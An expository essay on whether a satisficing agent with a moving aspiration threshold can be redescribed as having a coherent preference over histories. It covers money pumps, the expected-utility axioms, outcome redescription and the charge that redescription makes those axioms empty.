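# Can a moving aspiration threshold be redescribed as a coherent preference over histories?

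## Aspiration levels, outcomes and the axioms of expected utility

Satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people and firms decide when they have limited information and ability to calculate. A satisficer needs a standard for what counts as good enough, and in most accounts that standard rises after good results and falls after disappointing ones.

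An agent whose aspiration level moves can pay to get rid of something and then pay again to get it back, when nothing has changed except its own standard. Such an agent seems to contradict itself. Its defenders reply that critics have described its options incompletely. Whether this reply is fair matters to decision theorists and to people who argue about how advanced AI systems will behave, because one well-known argument about AI assumes that a capable agent will not let itself be exploited.

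### Good enough, and how it moves

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticizes the standard economic model of its day, in which an agent puts a value on every possible consequence of every option, attaches probabilities, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in situations of any complexity. The paper's main simplification is to use only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration threshold (psychologists say "aspiration level"), the lowest result the agent counts as good enough. The seller takes the first offer that meets it and stops looking.

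One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1 on this scale, though any reasonable seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that offers on a house tend to arrive one at a time, so the seller seldom has both offers at once. He also argued that where extra money matters less and less to a person, a function with a single step may be a tolerable approximation to a smooth utility function.

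The threshold can move. Simon proposed what his paper calls a "vague principle" that the threshold rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when the agent has trouble finding any. Lowering the threshold is useful because the agent will eventually find an option that meets it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows what can happen when the threshold does not fall.

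The main learning rule in that 2026 paper scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its margin above or below the threshold. If an action clears the threshold, its score is positive and grows with repetition, so the agent keeps choosing it. If every action falls short, all the scores are negative and the least-tried action has the score nearest zero, so the agent tries that one next and never settles on one action while the threshold stays out of reach.

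The rule by which the threshold changes with past results is an adaptation rule. Simon left its form open, and later authors have filled it in differently. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), where managers look for improvements in performance, the threshold is a running average:

a(t+1) = α · ΔP(t) + (1 − α) · a(t)

Here ΔP(t) is the latest change in performance and α is the speed of adjustment. With α at one half, a manager who aspired to a gain of 4 and got 10 will aspire to 7 next time. After enough bad periods the threshold can turn negative, and the manager will accept a decline. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) puts evolving thresholds into a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players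 switch actions only when their last pay-off fell below their threshold, and the probability of switching depends on the size of the shortfall.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Case-Based Optimization*, distinguish "realistic" from "ambitious" adjustment. A realistic agent almost always sets its threshold at an average of the old threshold and the best average performance so far. An ambitious agent infinitely often sets its threshold a fixed amount above that best performance. They prove that an agent with both habits, repeatedly choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, ends up choosing only machines that maximise expected utility. So a moving threshold is not in itself a defect, at least in the long run. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, report that there is still no generally accepted theory of how thresholds move. An argument about such agents should therefore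 not depend on one particular formula.

It also matters what the threshold is for. In an appendix, Simon returned to the house example and supposed that the seller knows the probabilities of the offers on each coming day. The best acceptance price for today is the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well afterwards, which the seller can compute by working back from the last day. This price changes from day to day even though the seller always wants the highest expected sale price. The threshold here is only a tool, and its movement is not evidence that the seller's preferences have changed. The hard case is an agent whose threshold affects how much it values the result, so that the same $16,000 is a success in May and a failure in June.

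### Outcomes, lotteries and four axioms

Such an agent looks suspect when one holds it up against expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The basic notion there is an outcome, what the agent's choice finally leads to. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a "description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about", and a good deal will turn on that "everything". A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome; a sure thing is a lottery with only one. An agent conforms to the theory if there is some function u, giving a number to each outcome o, such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

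Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o)

We multiply each outcome's number by its probability in the lottery, add up the results, and compare the totals across lotteries. The agent need not do this calculation or have any such numbers in its head, as long as its preferences match the ranking these totals give.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit some such function if they satisfy a short list of axioms. In the version that Gustafsson uses there are four, here for any lotteries X, Y and Z:

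- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

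*Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates a violation of independence with a person who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each option, so by independence the preference should not have flipped. A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra bar.

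All four axioms concern the pattern of an agent's preferences but don't specify what an outcome includes. An outcome could be a sum of money, or a sum of money together with the weather on the day it arrives.

### What a money pump is meant to show

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can end up paying for nothing. In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic is back at the full professorship and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

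This is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The academic could have avoided the loss by refusing every change. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject written with AI in mind, makes the same point with pizza toppings and calls the victim's behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

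The argument concerns the structure of the preferences and doesn't depend on how common corrupt deans are. Gustafsson holds that a single possible situation of this kind is enough, however unlikely, and that the size of the loss doesn't matter. But the victim must know the whole series of offers in advance, since someone who loses money to a better-informed trader may be rational but uninformed.

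The simple pump can fail under that last condition, because an agent that knows what is coming can predict its later choices and allow for them now, working back from the last choice to the first (backward induction). The academic can see that anyone holding the associate contract will pay to return to the full professorship. Trading the assistant contract for the associate one would therefore end with the academic back at the full professorship and $60 poorer, which the academic likes less than keeping the assistant contract. So the academic pays the dean once, for the assistant professorship, and stops there. The academic's preferences are still cyclic, but they have led only to a single $20 payment for something the academic prefers to the original offer.

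### An agent that pays to go back

The same machinery applies to a satisficer with a moving threshold. Take an agent whose results are sums of money. It values a result x under an aspiration threshold a as follows:

v(x, a) = (1 if x ≥ a, otherwise 0) + 0.01x

The value the agent assigns to an outcome depends almost entirely on whether it clears the threshold. The agent would need 100 extra units of money to make up for missing it, and no sum in the example is larger than 22. It values a lottery by the expected value of v, calculated with its threshold at the time.

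The agent starts with a threshold of 10 and holds a gamble, G, that pays 22 or 0 at even odds. The agent values G at ½ × 1.22 + ½ × 0 = 0.61. A trader offers a sure 11 in exchange for G and charges a fee of 1. The trade would leave the agent with 10, which exactly meets the threshold and is worth 1.10, so the agent accepts.

Having met its threshold, the agent raises it to 15. The sure 10 it holds is now below the threshold and is worth only 0.10. The trader offers G back for another fee of 1. After both fees, G pays 20 or −2, which is worth ½ × 1.20 + ½ × (−0.02) = 0.59, so the agent accepts again and ends up with the gamble it began with, having paid 2 in fees.

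| Offer | Threshold | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up G for a sure 11, fee 1 | 10 | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Give up the sure sum for G, fee 1 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The result does not depend on the new threshold being exactly 15. Reaching 15 takes an ambitious adaptation rule, but any new threshold above 10 and no higher than 20 produces the same numbers. An agent that averaged its old threshold of 10 with the 11 it traded for would arrive at 10.5 and would still pay to go back. The change in threshold does not justify the loss of 2 units either. Both 22 and 20 clear the old and new thresholds, and both 0 and −2 miss them, so G is worth 0.61 and G minus 2 is worth 0.59 under either threshold. The agent has therefore done worse by both standards than if it had refused to trade.

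The term 0.01x adds a slight preference for more money to an agent that is supposed to care only about having enough, so that the agent counts the fees as a loss. Without this term, on Simon's original scale of 1 and 0, G is worth 0.5 both before and after the trades. With its threshold at 15, such an agent could pay 7 units and count itself exactly as well off as before. Gustafsson points out that freely losing money is not irrational if you do not prefer having more of it, and Arbital makes the same assumption explicit. A pump requires a loss in something the agent cares about, but this need not be money. A trader could hand back to a pure threshold agent a version of G that pays 22 with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5. The agent would still take it over a sure 11, which misses the threshold, and would have lost 0.02 on its own scale.

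Foresight blocks this pump too. Before giving up G, the agent can work out that once it holds the sure sum, its threshold will rise and it will pay to swap back. Accepting the sure 11 therefore leads to G minus 2, worth 0.59, while refusing leaves it with G, worth 0.61, so it refuses and pays nothing. An agent that chose the best plan without predicting its later choices would still be pumped, because it would plan to take the sure sum and keep it, for 1.10, and then abandon the plan once its threshold moved. The agent with foresight avoids this loss, but only by passing up a result that its present threshold values far more than G, because it can't trust itself to keep it. It also has to know its own adaptation rule. If only the trader knows the rule, the loss is better evidence of ignorance than of irrationality.

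So the simple pump works only on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. Moving thresholds may still be open to exploitation, because Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump for cyclic preferences that works on agents who look ahead. It is less clear whether this agent has cyclic preferences. Its choices at different thresholds, taken together, form a cycle: it prefers a sure 10 to G, G to G minus 2, and G minus 2 to a sure 10. But it never has all three preferences at once. At any fixed threshold it maximises the expected value of v, and so satisfies all four axioms. Gustafsson's pumps stipulate that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout. Some philosophers object that agents may revise their preferences and so escape. Gustafsson answers that there is nothing wrong with revising them, but that escaping by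 adopting new preferences does not vindicate the old ones. Here the rise in the threshold, if it counts as a revision, makes the agent exploitable instead of helping it escape.

The agent may have a single set of preferences over sums of money that is circular, and therefore incoherent. Or "a sure 10" may describe two different outcomes, a 10 that is good enough and a 10 that is not. In that case, the agent's critics have misdescribed it by treating the two as the same outcome, which leaves out something the agent plainly cares about.

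## The case for counting the threshold as part of the outcome

The agent's defenders rely on expected utility theory's existing requirement that an outcome include everything the agent cares about, which for this agent includes whether a sum is good enough.

### What an outcome has to include

The statistician Leonard Savage, who published a version of the theory in 1954, distinguished states of the world, acts, and consequences, his word for outcomes. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) point out in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that this approach requires a consequence to have the same utility in every state. Hot soup doesn't meet this requirement for a diner who likes soup on cold days and salad on warm ones. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) use this diner in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* to show how a choice can depend on something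 missing from the description of the options. The obvious fix is to include the weather in the consequence, so that on a cold day the diner chooses between soup in the cold and salad in the cold.

A threshold can change what an outcome is worth, as the weather can, except that the threshold belongs to the agent. If $16,000 is worth a lot to the house seller when the threshold is $15,000 and very little when it is $20,000, then "$16,000" alone is not a consequence in Savage's sense, though "$16,000 against a threshold of $15,000" might be.

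Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, goes further and objects to calling this a redescription. The word suggests that sums of money or slices of cake are the correct description by default, and that adding to them is illegitimate. But people also care about politeness, safety, fairness and regret. An outcome could be a complete possible world, including everything that would be the case if the agent acted in a certain way. Schwarz also mentions a narrower option, from the philosopher David Lewis, in which an outcome specifies just enough to settle how good things are by the agent's own standards. Either way, the threshold is part of the outcome from the start if the agent cares about clearing it.

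Schwarz thinks much of the quarrel is verbal. Economists want a utility function over goods because they can derive laws of supply and demand from it. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are, and Schwarz accepts that an account this general will fit any behaviour.

### The polite guest

The best-known precedent for the defence is an example in Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A guest has first pick from a plate of cake. When the plate holds three pieces, x, y and z, in increasing order of size, the guest takes y. When it holds only x and y, the guest takes x. Out of good manners, the guest never takes the largest piece and settles for the next one down, and few people would call that foolish.

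These choices break a modest condition on rational choice, often called contraction consistency. If a person picks y when x, y and z are all available, they should still pick y when only x and y are. No single ranking of the three pieces could produce the guest's choices, because the guest takes y over x with z on the plate and x over y without it.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) criticizes the strategy, but gives two redescriptions that remove the violation. The first adds what is left for the other person. The small plate then offers "x for me, y for the other" and "y for me, x for the other", while each option on the large plate leaves two pieces for the other to choose from. The two plates have no option in common, so the condition does not apply to them. The second describes each piece by its rank. The guest then takes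 the next-to-largest piece both times, so there is no reversal.

Baccelli and Mongin hold that the condition is satisfied only vacuously in both cases. That seems right for the first but too harsh on the second. The second redescription adds only the feature the guest cares about, rank, and the guest can still violate the condition. If the options are ranks, the small plate offers two of the three options on the large one, so a guest who took the next-to-largest piece from three and the largest from two would violate it.

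Sen instead concluded from the example that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. This helps defenders of the threshold agent, because it means critics can't use the agent's trades alone to show that it is inconsistent. But showing that the agent is consistent still requires saying what its objectives are.

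In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts when an acquaintance offers her tea at his home, but declines both when he offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who tell a version with coffee and marijuana, distinguish this case from the cake example. The woman learns something about her host from the larger menu, and her standards stay the same. The polite guest learns nothing new about cake from the third piece, but the guest's criterion itself refers to the menu. A threshold can move for either reason. A house seller who learns from early offers that the market is strong, and so raises the acceptance price, is like the woman, and ordinary expected utility theory handles this as a change in probabilities. The agent that sold G and bought it back is like the guest, because the sure sum stopped being good enough even though the agent had learned nothing about the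 sum or G.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also give redescription a general form. They replace each option x with a pair consisting of x and the class of menus from which choosing x counts as the same thing with respect to the relevant feature. If all menus count as the same, the pairs add nothing to the standard theory. If no two menus count as the same, any pattern of choice fits some ranking. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, and a threshold provides one by grouping together past histories that leave the agent with the same threshold. For example, an agent that starts with a threshold of 10, receives 14 and averages the two arrives at 12, as does an agent that starts at 11 and receives 13. If the threshold is all that matters about the past, the two agents should treat every later offer in the same way, and we could observe it if they did not.

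### One preference over pairs

The reply for thresholds now takes only a few steps. Let an outcome be a pair (x, a), where x is a result and a is the threshold in force when it arrives. Call this a threshold-indexed outcome. Give every pair a utility by the same formula as v:

u(x, a) = (1 if x ≥ a, otherwise 0) + 0.01x

Only the role of a is different. With v, the agent plugged in whatever threshold it had at the moment of choice. In u the threshold is part of what the agent gets, and the function itself never changes. A lottery L now assigns a probability to each pair, and the agent ranks lotteries by

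U(L) = Σ p_L(x, a) · u(x, a)

Any agent that ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the four axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because U gives each lottery one number, and the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. For independence, mix X with Z so that X has probability p. The mixture's score is p · U(X) + (1 − p) · U(Z). Replacing X with a worse lottery Y lowers the score by p · (U(X) − U(Y)), whatever Z is, so the mixture with X is still better. For continuity, suppose U(X) > U(Y) > U(Z). As p approaches 1, the mixture's score approaches U(X), and as p approaches 0, it approaches U(Z), so some mixtures of X and Z score more than Y and others score less.

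The proof does not depend on this particular u. Any function from pairs to numbers would do, including one with no step in it.

The agent's circular choices also straighten out. With the thresholds written in, they become four outcomes in a row:

- a sure 10 under a threshold of 10, worth 1.10
- G under a threshold of 10, worth 0.61
- G minus 2 under a threshold of 15, worth 0.59
- a sure 10 under a threshold of 15, worth 0.10

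The first and last items looked like the same thing, and that made a circle out of a line.

A preference over pairs of result and threshold is enough when only one result counts. An agent that receives many results needs a preference over whole histories, but the same construction works. The adaptation rule determines each threshold from the starting threshold and the results so far, so a list of results fixes the list of pairs, and the agent can add up their utilities. Suppose it starts at 10 and averages its threshold with each new result. If it gets 10 and then 14, it meets the threshold both times and scores 2.24. If it gets 14 first, the threshold rises to 12, the 10 falls short, and the total is 1.24. The agent therefore has a coherent preference over histories in which it prefers the rising sequence, although the total money is the same. Economists have built formal models of habit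 and disappointment in a similar way.

### Two readings of the same agent

There are now two descriptions of an agent with a moving threshold. On the changing-preference reading, its preferences over sums of money change when the threshold moves. Its ranking when the threshold is 10 differs from its ranking when the threshold is 15, but each satisfies all four axioms. The axioms don't require preferences to stay the same over time, so the agent never violates them. If anything is wrong, it is the sequence of preferences, as with someone who pays for a tattoo at twenty and pays to have it removed at forty.

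On the fixed-preference reading, the agent has always had one preference over pairs or histories. The rankings at 10 and at 15 are parts of that preference, each covering the outcomes that share a threshold. The two readings give different answers only when a choice will move the threshold.

The fixed preference also contains more than the slices do, because it compares outcomes across thresholds. Adding 5 to the utility of every outcome with a threshold of 15 changes neither momentary ranking, since everything within that slice rises by the same amount. But the agent now considers a sure 10 much better under the higher threshold than under the lower one. So a complete record of the agent's preferences at each threshold does not determine a single u. Someone who adopts the fixed-preference reading has to say how the agent compares a success by low standards with a failure by high ones. The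 function used here reflects the simplest assumption, that the agent cares about clearing its threshold and slightly about money, but not about how high the threshold is for its own sake.

### The two offers again

We can now apply u to the trader's two offers, which are to swap G for a sure 11 and then to swap back, each for a fee of 1. Suppose that the agent knows about both offers in advance, that agreeing to the first trade will raise its threshold to 15, and that the trader pays out only after trading ends. The agent has three plans to compare.

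| Plan | Final outcome | Value by the present threshold | Value by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the first offer | G, threshold 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Accept the first, decline the second | A sure 10, threshold 15 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Accept both | G minus 2, threshold 15 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

By u the best plan is to decline, so the agent keeps G and pays nothing.

The reply's defenders set out to show that an apparently incoherent agent, which paid two fees to end up where it began, was coherent after all. The redescription does not show that this exploited behaviour is rational, because it describes a different agent. The agent with preference u takes its own future threshold into account and therefore does not pay two fees to return to where it began.

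An agent with changing preferences that looks ahead also declines the first offer, because it predicts that it will swap back. But the two readings still differ if the trader makes only the first offer and then leaves. The agent with changing preferences accepts, because the sure 10 is the better result by its present threshold. The agent with the fixed preference u turns down this certain success, because it expects the sure 10 to count as a failure by the time it arrives. Some people do behave this way, and won't fly business class even once in case it spoils economy for them. But it is an odd way to treat an offer, and anyone who uses u to defend the moving threshold has to accept this behavior.

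The result also depends on which threshold the agent uses to judge its final holding. Suppose it uses the one in force when it first secured that holding. Then the sure 10 is judged against a threshold of 10 and is worth 1.10, and the best plan is to accept the first offer and refuse the second. The agent again avoids the pump, this time by keeping the sure sum. The claim that the threshold is part of the outcome must therefore specify which threshold, although paying both fees is not worthwhile under either choice.

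An agent could hold u and still pay both fees if it misjudged its own adaptation rule. Suppose it assigns probability q to the threshold staying at 10 after the first trade. If the threshold stays, the agent keeps the sure 10, worth 1.10, and if it rises, the agent swaps back and ends with 0.59. Accepting the first offer is then worth 0.59 + 0.51q, which exceeds the 0.61 from declining when q is above about 0.04. So the agent should decline only if it is at least about 96 per cent sure that the threshold will rise. Seeing an agent go round once is therefore poor evidence of incoherence, but seeing it go round ten times is better evidence, because it has had repeated chances to learn the rule.

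A taste for high standards would have the same effect. If the agent valued a threshold of 15 over a threshold of 10 by more than 0.02 for its own sake, it would accept both trades and be glad it did, because the fees would have bought it a higher standard. That preference is coherent, and a few people may have it, but saying that the agent has it is a further claim. One could test this claim by offering to raise the agent's threshold without any trade in G. Without such a test, the only reason to assume the extra 0.02 is that it makes the preference fit the behaviour.

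### Wealth or income

Economists have had much the same argument about money. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, call it a fundamental and widely used assumption that people judge risky actions by their final wealth. In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that this assumption has absurd consequences when combined with expected utility. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple version of the proof. Their example is a person who would turn down an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100 at any level of wealth above 100. If extra money never becomes more valuable as this person gets richer, the person must also turn down any even gamble with a loss of 1,680, even if the possible gain is a billion.

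The argument depends on how much an extra unit of money is worth at different levels of wealth. Refusing the small gamble implies that an extra unit is worth at most 100/110 as much to the person at 110 above their present wealth as at 100 below it. Those points are 210 apart, and the same holds at every level of wealth, so the value of an extra unit falls by at least an eleventh with every further 210. If an extra unit is worth 1 at present wealth, the first 210 gained adds at most 210 in value, the next 210 adds at most 191, and so on, so no gain, however large, can add more than 2,310. The first 210 lost takes away at least 210 in value, and the next 210 at least 231. After eight such steps, the person has lost 1,680 in money and at least about 2,400 in value, which is more than any gain could make up for.

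Rabin and Richard Thaler concluded that expected utility theory is implausible. Cox and Sadiraj reply that the proof refutes only the version in which the prizes are amounts of final wealth. If the prizes are amounts of income, the theory can describe an unremarkable person who refuses the small gamble, because she would need a possible gain of about 149 to risk losing 100, but who accepts a possible loss of 1,680 for a possible gain of 3,412. Safra and Segal found that arguments like Rabin's also work against many rivals of expected utility theory, which suggests that the way the prizes are described is at least part of the problem.

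Income alone can't explain why rich people take risks that poor people avoid. Cox and Sadiraj therefore offer a third model, in which each prize is a pair of initial wealth and income, and a single utility function ranks the pairs. They give a function that produces the same sensible figures, and show that economists can still use the standard measures of risk aversion with it. This model is very close to u(x, a). Initial wealth, like the threshold a, is a background level that affects how much the result is worth without simply being added to it or subtracted from it.

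Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, agrees that the axioms don't require preferences to be over final wealth, but sees a problem with dropping that assumption. Suppose we describe a person by a separate preference over gains and losses at each level of wealth. At a wealth of 1,000, this person refuses an even chance of losing 10 or winning 11. At a wealth of 0, the same person prefers an even chance of 990 or 1,011 to a sure 1,000, because the difference seems too small to worry about. Suppose the person, starting from 0, is then offered the second gamble in two stages, first 1,000 in cash and then the chance to lose 10 or win 11, with a last opportunity to refuse. We can't tell from the separate preferences what the person will do. They belong to what Rubinstein calls "two selves", and the theory needs a further assumption about how the conflict between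 them is resolved.

Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, describes Adam, who starts with one preference over whole lifetimes of apples. Some mild-looking assumptions about impatience then commit him to giving up an apple a day for life, starting on day 18, in return for one apple now. To escape this, Adam splits into daily selves, each of which prefers having an apple tomorrow to having it today and doesn't care about anything later. Eve gives Adam an apple, and each time he is about to eat, she offers to take it back and add another one tomorrow. He agrees every day and never eats. If he could predict what his later selves would do, he would eat on the first or second day.

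The selves that Eve exploits fit the changing-preference reading, and Cox and Sadiraj's function over pairs of wealth and income fits the fixed-preference one. But the function alone does not determine the choice in Rubinstein's two-stage gamble. Once the person has received the 1,000, a loss of 10 could count as an income of −10 on a wealth of 1,000, or an income of 990 on a wealth of 0. The first description favours refusing and the second favours accepting, so the theory needs a rule for when income becomes wealth.

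## The charge that redescription makes the axioms empty

Including the threshold in the description of the outcome removed the cycle from the agent's preferences, and the same move can remove any cycle. Whenever an agent pays to end up where it began, someone can find a difference between its first holding and its last and say that the agent cares about that difference. Critics object that if every such redescription is acceptable, the axioms rule out no behaviour. This charge is nearly as old as the axioms. Gustafsson traces it to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, which also introduced the example of the academic and the corrupt dean.

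### When zero is no longer zero

Two early statements of the charge came in response to a puzzle that the French economist Allais published in 1953. A person will draw one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls and makes two choices about the prizes, given here in millions of francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
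| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice, where it guarantees a fortune, and the risky one in the second, where the chance of getting nothing is about the same either way. No utility function over sums of money allows this. Preferring the safe option in the first choice requires 0.11 · u(100) to be greater than 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0), and preferring the risky option in the second requires it to be smaller. The two choices differ only in what balls 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those balls pay the same whichever option the person takes. Savage's counterpart of independence, the sure-thing principle, therefore requires the same preference, safe or risky, in both choices.

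One reply is that the two zeros under ball 11 are different outcomes. Someone who gives up a certain 100 million and then draws ball 11 will regret it bitterly. In the second choice they would probably have won nothing anyway. If the first zero is "0 with regret" and the second is "0 without regret", the options no longer match up in the way the principle requires, and the violation disappears. Howard Raiffa described this reply in 1968 without endorsing it. As Baccelli and Mongin recount, he complained that its flexibility had a drawback: "no longer is zero the same as zero".

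Amos Tversky made the point more generally in 1975. If nothing limits how we interpret the consequences, we can always interpret them so that the axioms hold, and the theory is then empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson wrote that a different axiom of Savage's would become a tautology if people redefined the consequences at every apparent violation. They asked for a balance between redefining the consequences and accepting that the axiom has been violated.

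Both halves of Tversky's complaint matter for an agent with a moving threshold. A theory that fits every pattern of trades can't predict what the agent will do next. It also can't give the agent a reason to think it has made a mistake, as the money pump was meant to do.

### Maurice stays at home

The philosopher John Broome turned this complaint into an argument about the nature of rationality in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His target is the view, which goes back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. An extreme Humean adds nothing to this. A moderate Humean adds that a person can't rationally hold certain preferences together, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Expected utility theory, if we take it as a complete account of practical rationality,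 is a moderate Humean view, because its axioms concern only how preferences fit together.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) sets out in full the reasons of Maurice, Broome's example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and he considers this choice cultured. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences are cyclic, yet he has a sensible reason for each. He can defend himself by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. He ranks staying at home when the alternative is Rome first, visiting Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering last.

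The defence works just as well when someone has no sensible reasons for their preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, only because he dislikes the idea of certain shares when he sees them beside certain others. Herb can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom. Anyone whose preferences among three options form a circle can do the same.

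"Where will it all end?" Broome asks. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, but his preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are not transitive.
3. If the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes, his preferences are transitive after all.
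4. If people may always split outcomes like this, transitivity excludes nothing.
5. To prevent that, we must either refuse to count some outcomes as different, or allow the split but hold that rationality sometimes requires indifference between the parts.
6. A moderate Humean can do neither.
7. A moderate Humean must therefore accept any pattern of preferences, as an extreme Humean does.

The argument depends mostly on steps 5 and 6. If Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home but must be indifferent between them, his preferences are irrational again. He prefers the first to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the second, so by transitivity he must prefer the first way of staying at home to the second, which contradicts the indifference. But a Humean thinks that rationality can't forbid a preference because of its content when it is consistent with everything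 else the person prefers, and a requirement of indifference does this. Refusing to count the two as different outcomes amounts to the same prohibition. Broome accepts rules of this kind and rejects Humeanism.

Broome's conclusion is about practical preferences, meaning preferences between things a person could have to choose between. Maurice never has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down only Rome, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means refusing it. If we label every option with its alternative, Maurice's three choices contain six outcomes, each occurring in only one choice. Transitivity still limits his preferences as a whole, but it can connect the choices only through comparisons he will never have to act on. He can fill those in however he likes, so transitivity leaves him free to choose either option in each of the three cases.

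The agent with a moving threshold is in a somewhat different position, because its first trade is a choice between outcomes with different thresholds. A defender who writes the threshold into the outcome, adds nothing else, and uses the function u from the previous section must predict that an agent that knows what is coming will decline the first trade. This redescription is therefore not empty. But if the agent accepts the trade anyway, the axioms allow the defender to add more to the description of the outcome.

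### Every policy maximises some utility function

Maurice's case concerns only transitivity, but a short proof extends the result to all four axioms and to any behaviour whatever. Let a policy be a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might reach, where the situation includes everything that has happened so far. Take any policy, and give each complete history h a utility as follows:

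u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, otherwise 0

If the agent follows the policy, its expected utility is 1, because it does what the policy prescribes in every history that chance could produce. No history is worth more than 1, so following the policy is optimal. An agent that departs from the policy at some point with probability d has an expected utility of 1 − d, so any other optimal policy differs only in situations that have no chance of arising. As the previous section showed, any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of a fixed function satisfies the four axioms. An agent can therefore satisfy all four while following any policy, however erratic or expensive.

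After a single slip, this agent gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to return to the policy. If histories contain a finite number of actions, we can fix this by letting the utility of a history be minus the number of actions in it that depart from the policy. From any point onwards, even after a slip, the agent then does best by following the policy, since that adds no further departures. Foresight won't change its behaviour either, because the agent will predict that it will follow the policy later, and it has no reason to prevent this.

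The relevant policy in the running example accepts both of the trader's offers. The function u(x, a) from the previous section and the new function rank the three possible plans very differently.

| Plan | Value by u(x, a) | Value by the function built from "accept, accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the first offer | 0.61 | 0 |
| Accept the first, decline the second | 0.10 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0.59 | 1 |

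An agent with the new function pays 2 in fees, gets back the gamble it began with, and has achieved exactly what it wanted. The function doesn't depend on the fees, so the agent would be just as satisfied to pay 2,000. The trader hasn't exploited the agent in the relevant sense, because the agent has lost nothing it cares about. But we could equally have built a function that gives 1 to declining the first offer, or to accepting the first and declining the second. Each of the three plans is best according to some utility function over histories, so an observer who knows only that the agent satisfies the axioms can't predict either of its answers.

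The new function just copies the policy, so writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do in every situation. The formula for u(x, a) predicts how the agent will respond to offers nobody has made yet, so a different response would refute it. That is a good reason to prefer u(x, a) as an account of the agent, but it does not come from the axioms, which both functions satisfy.

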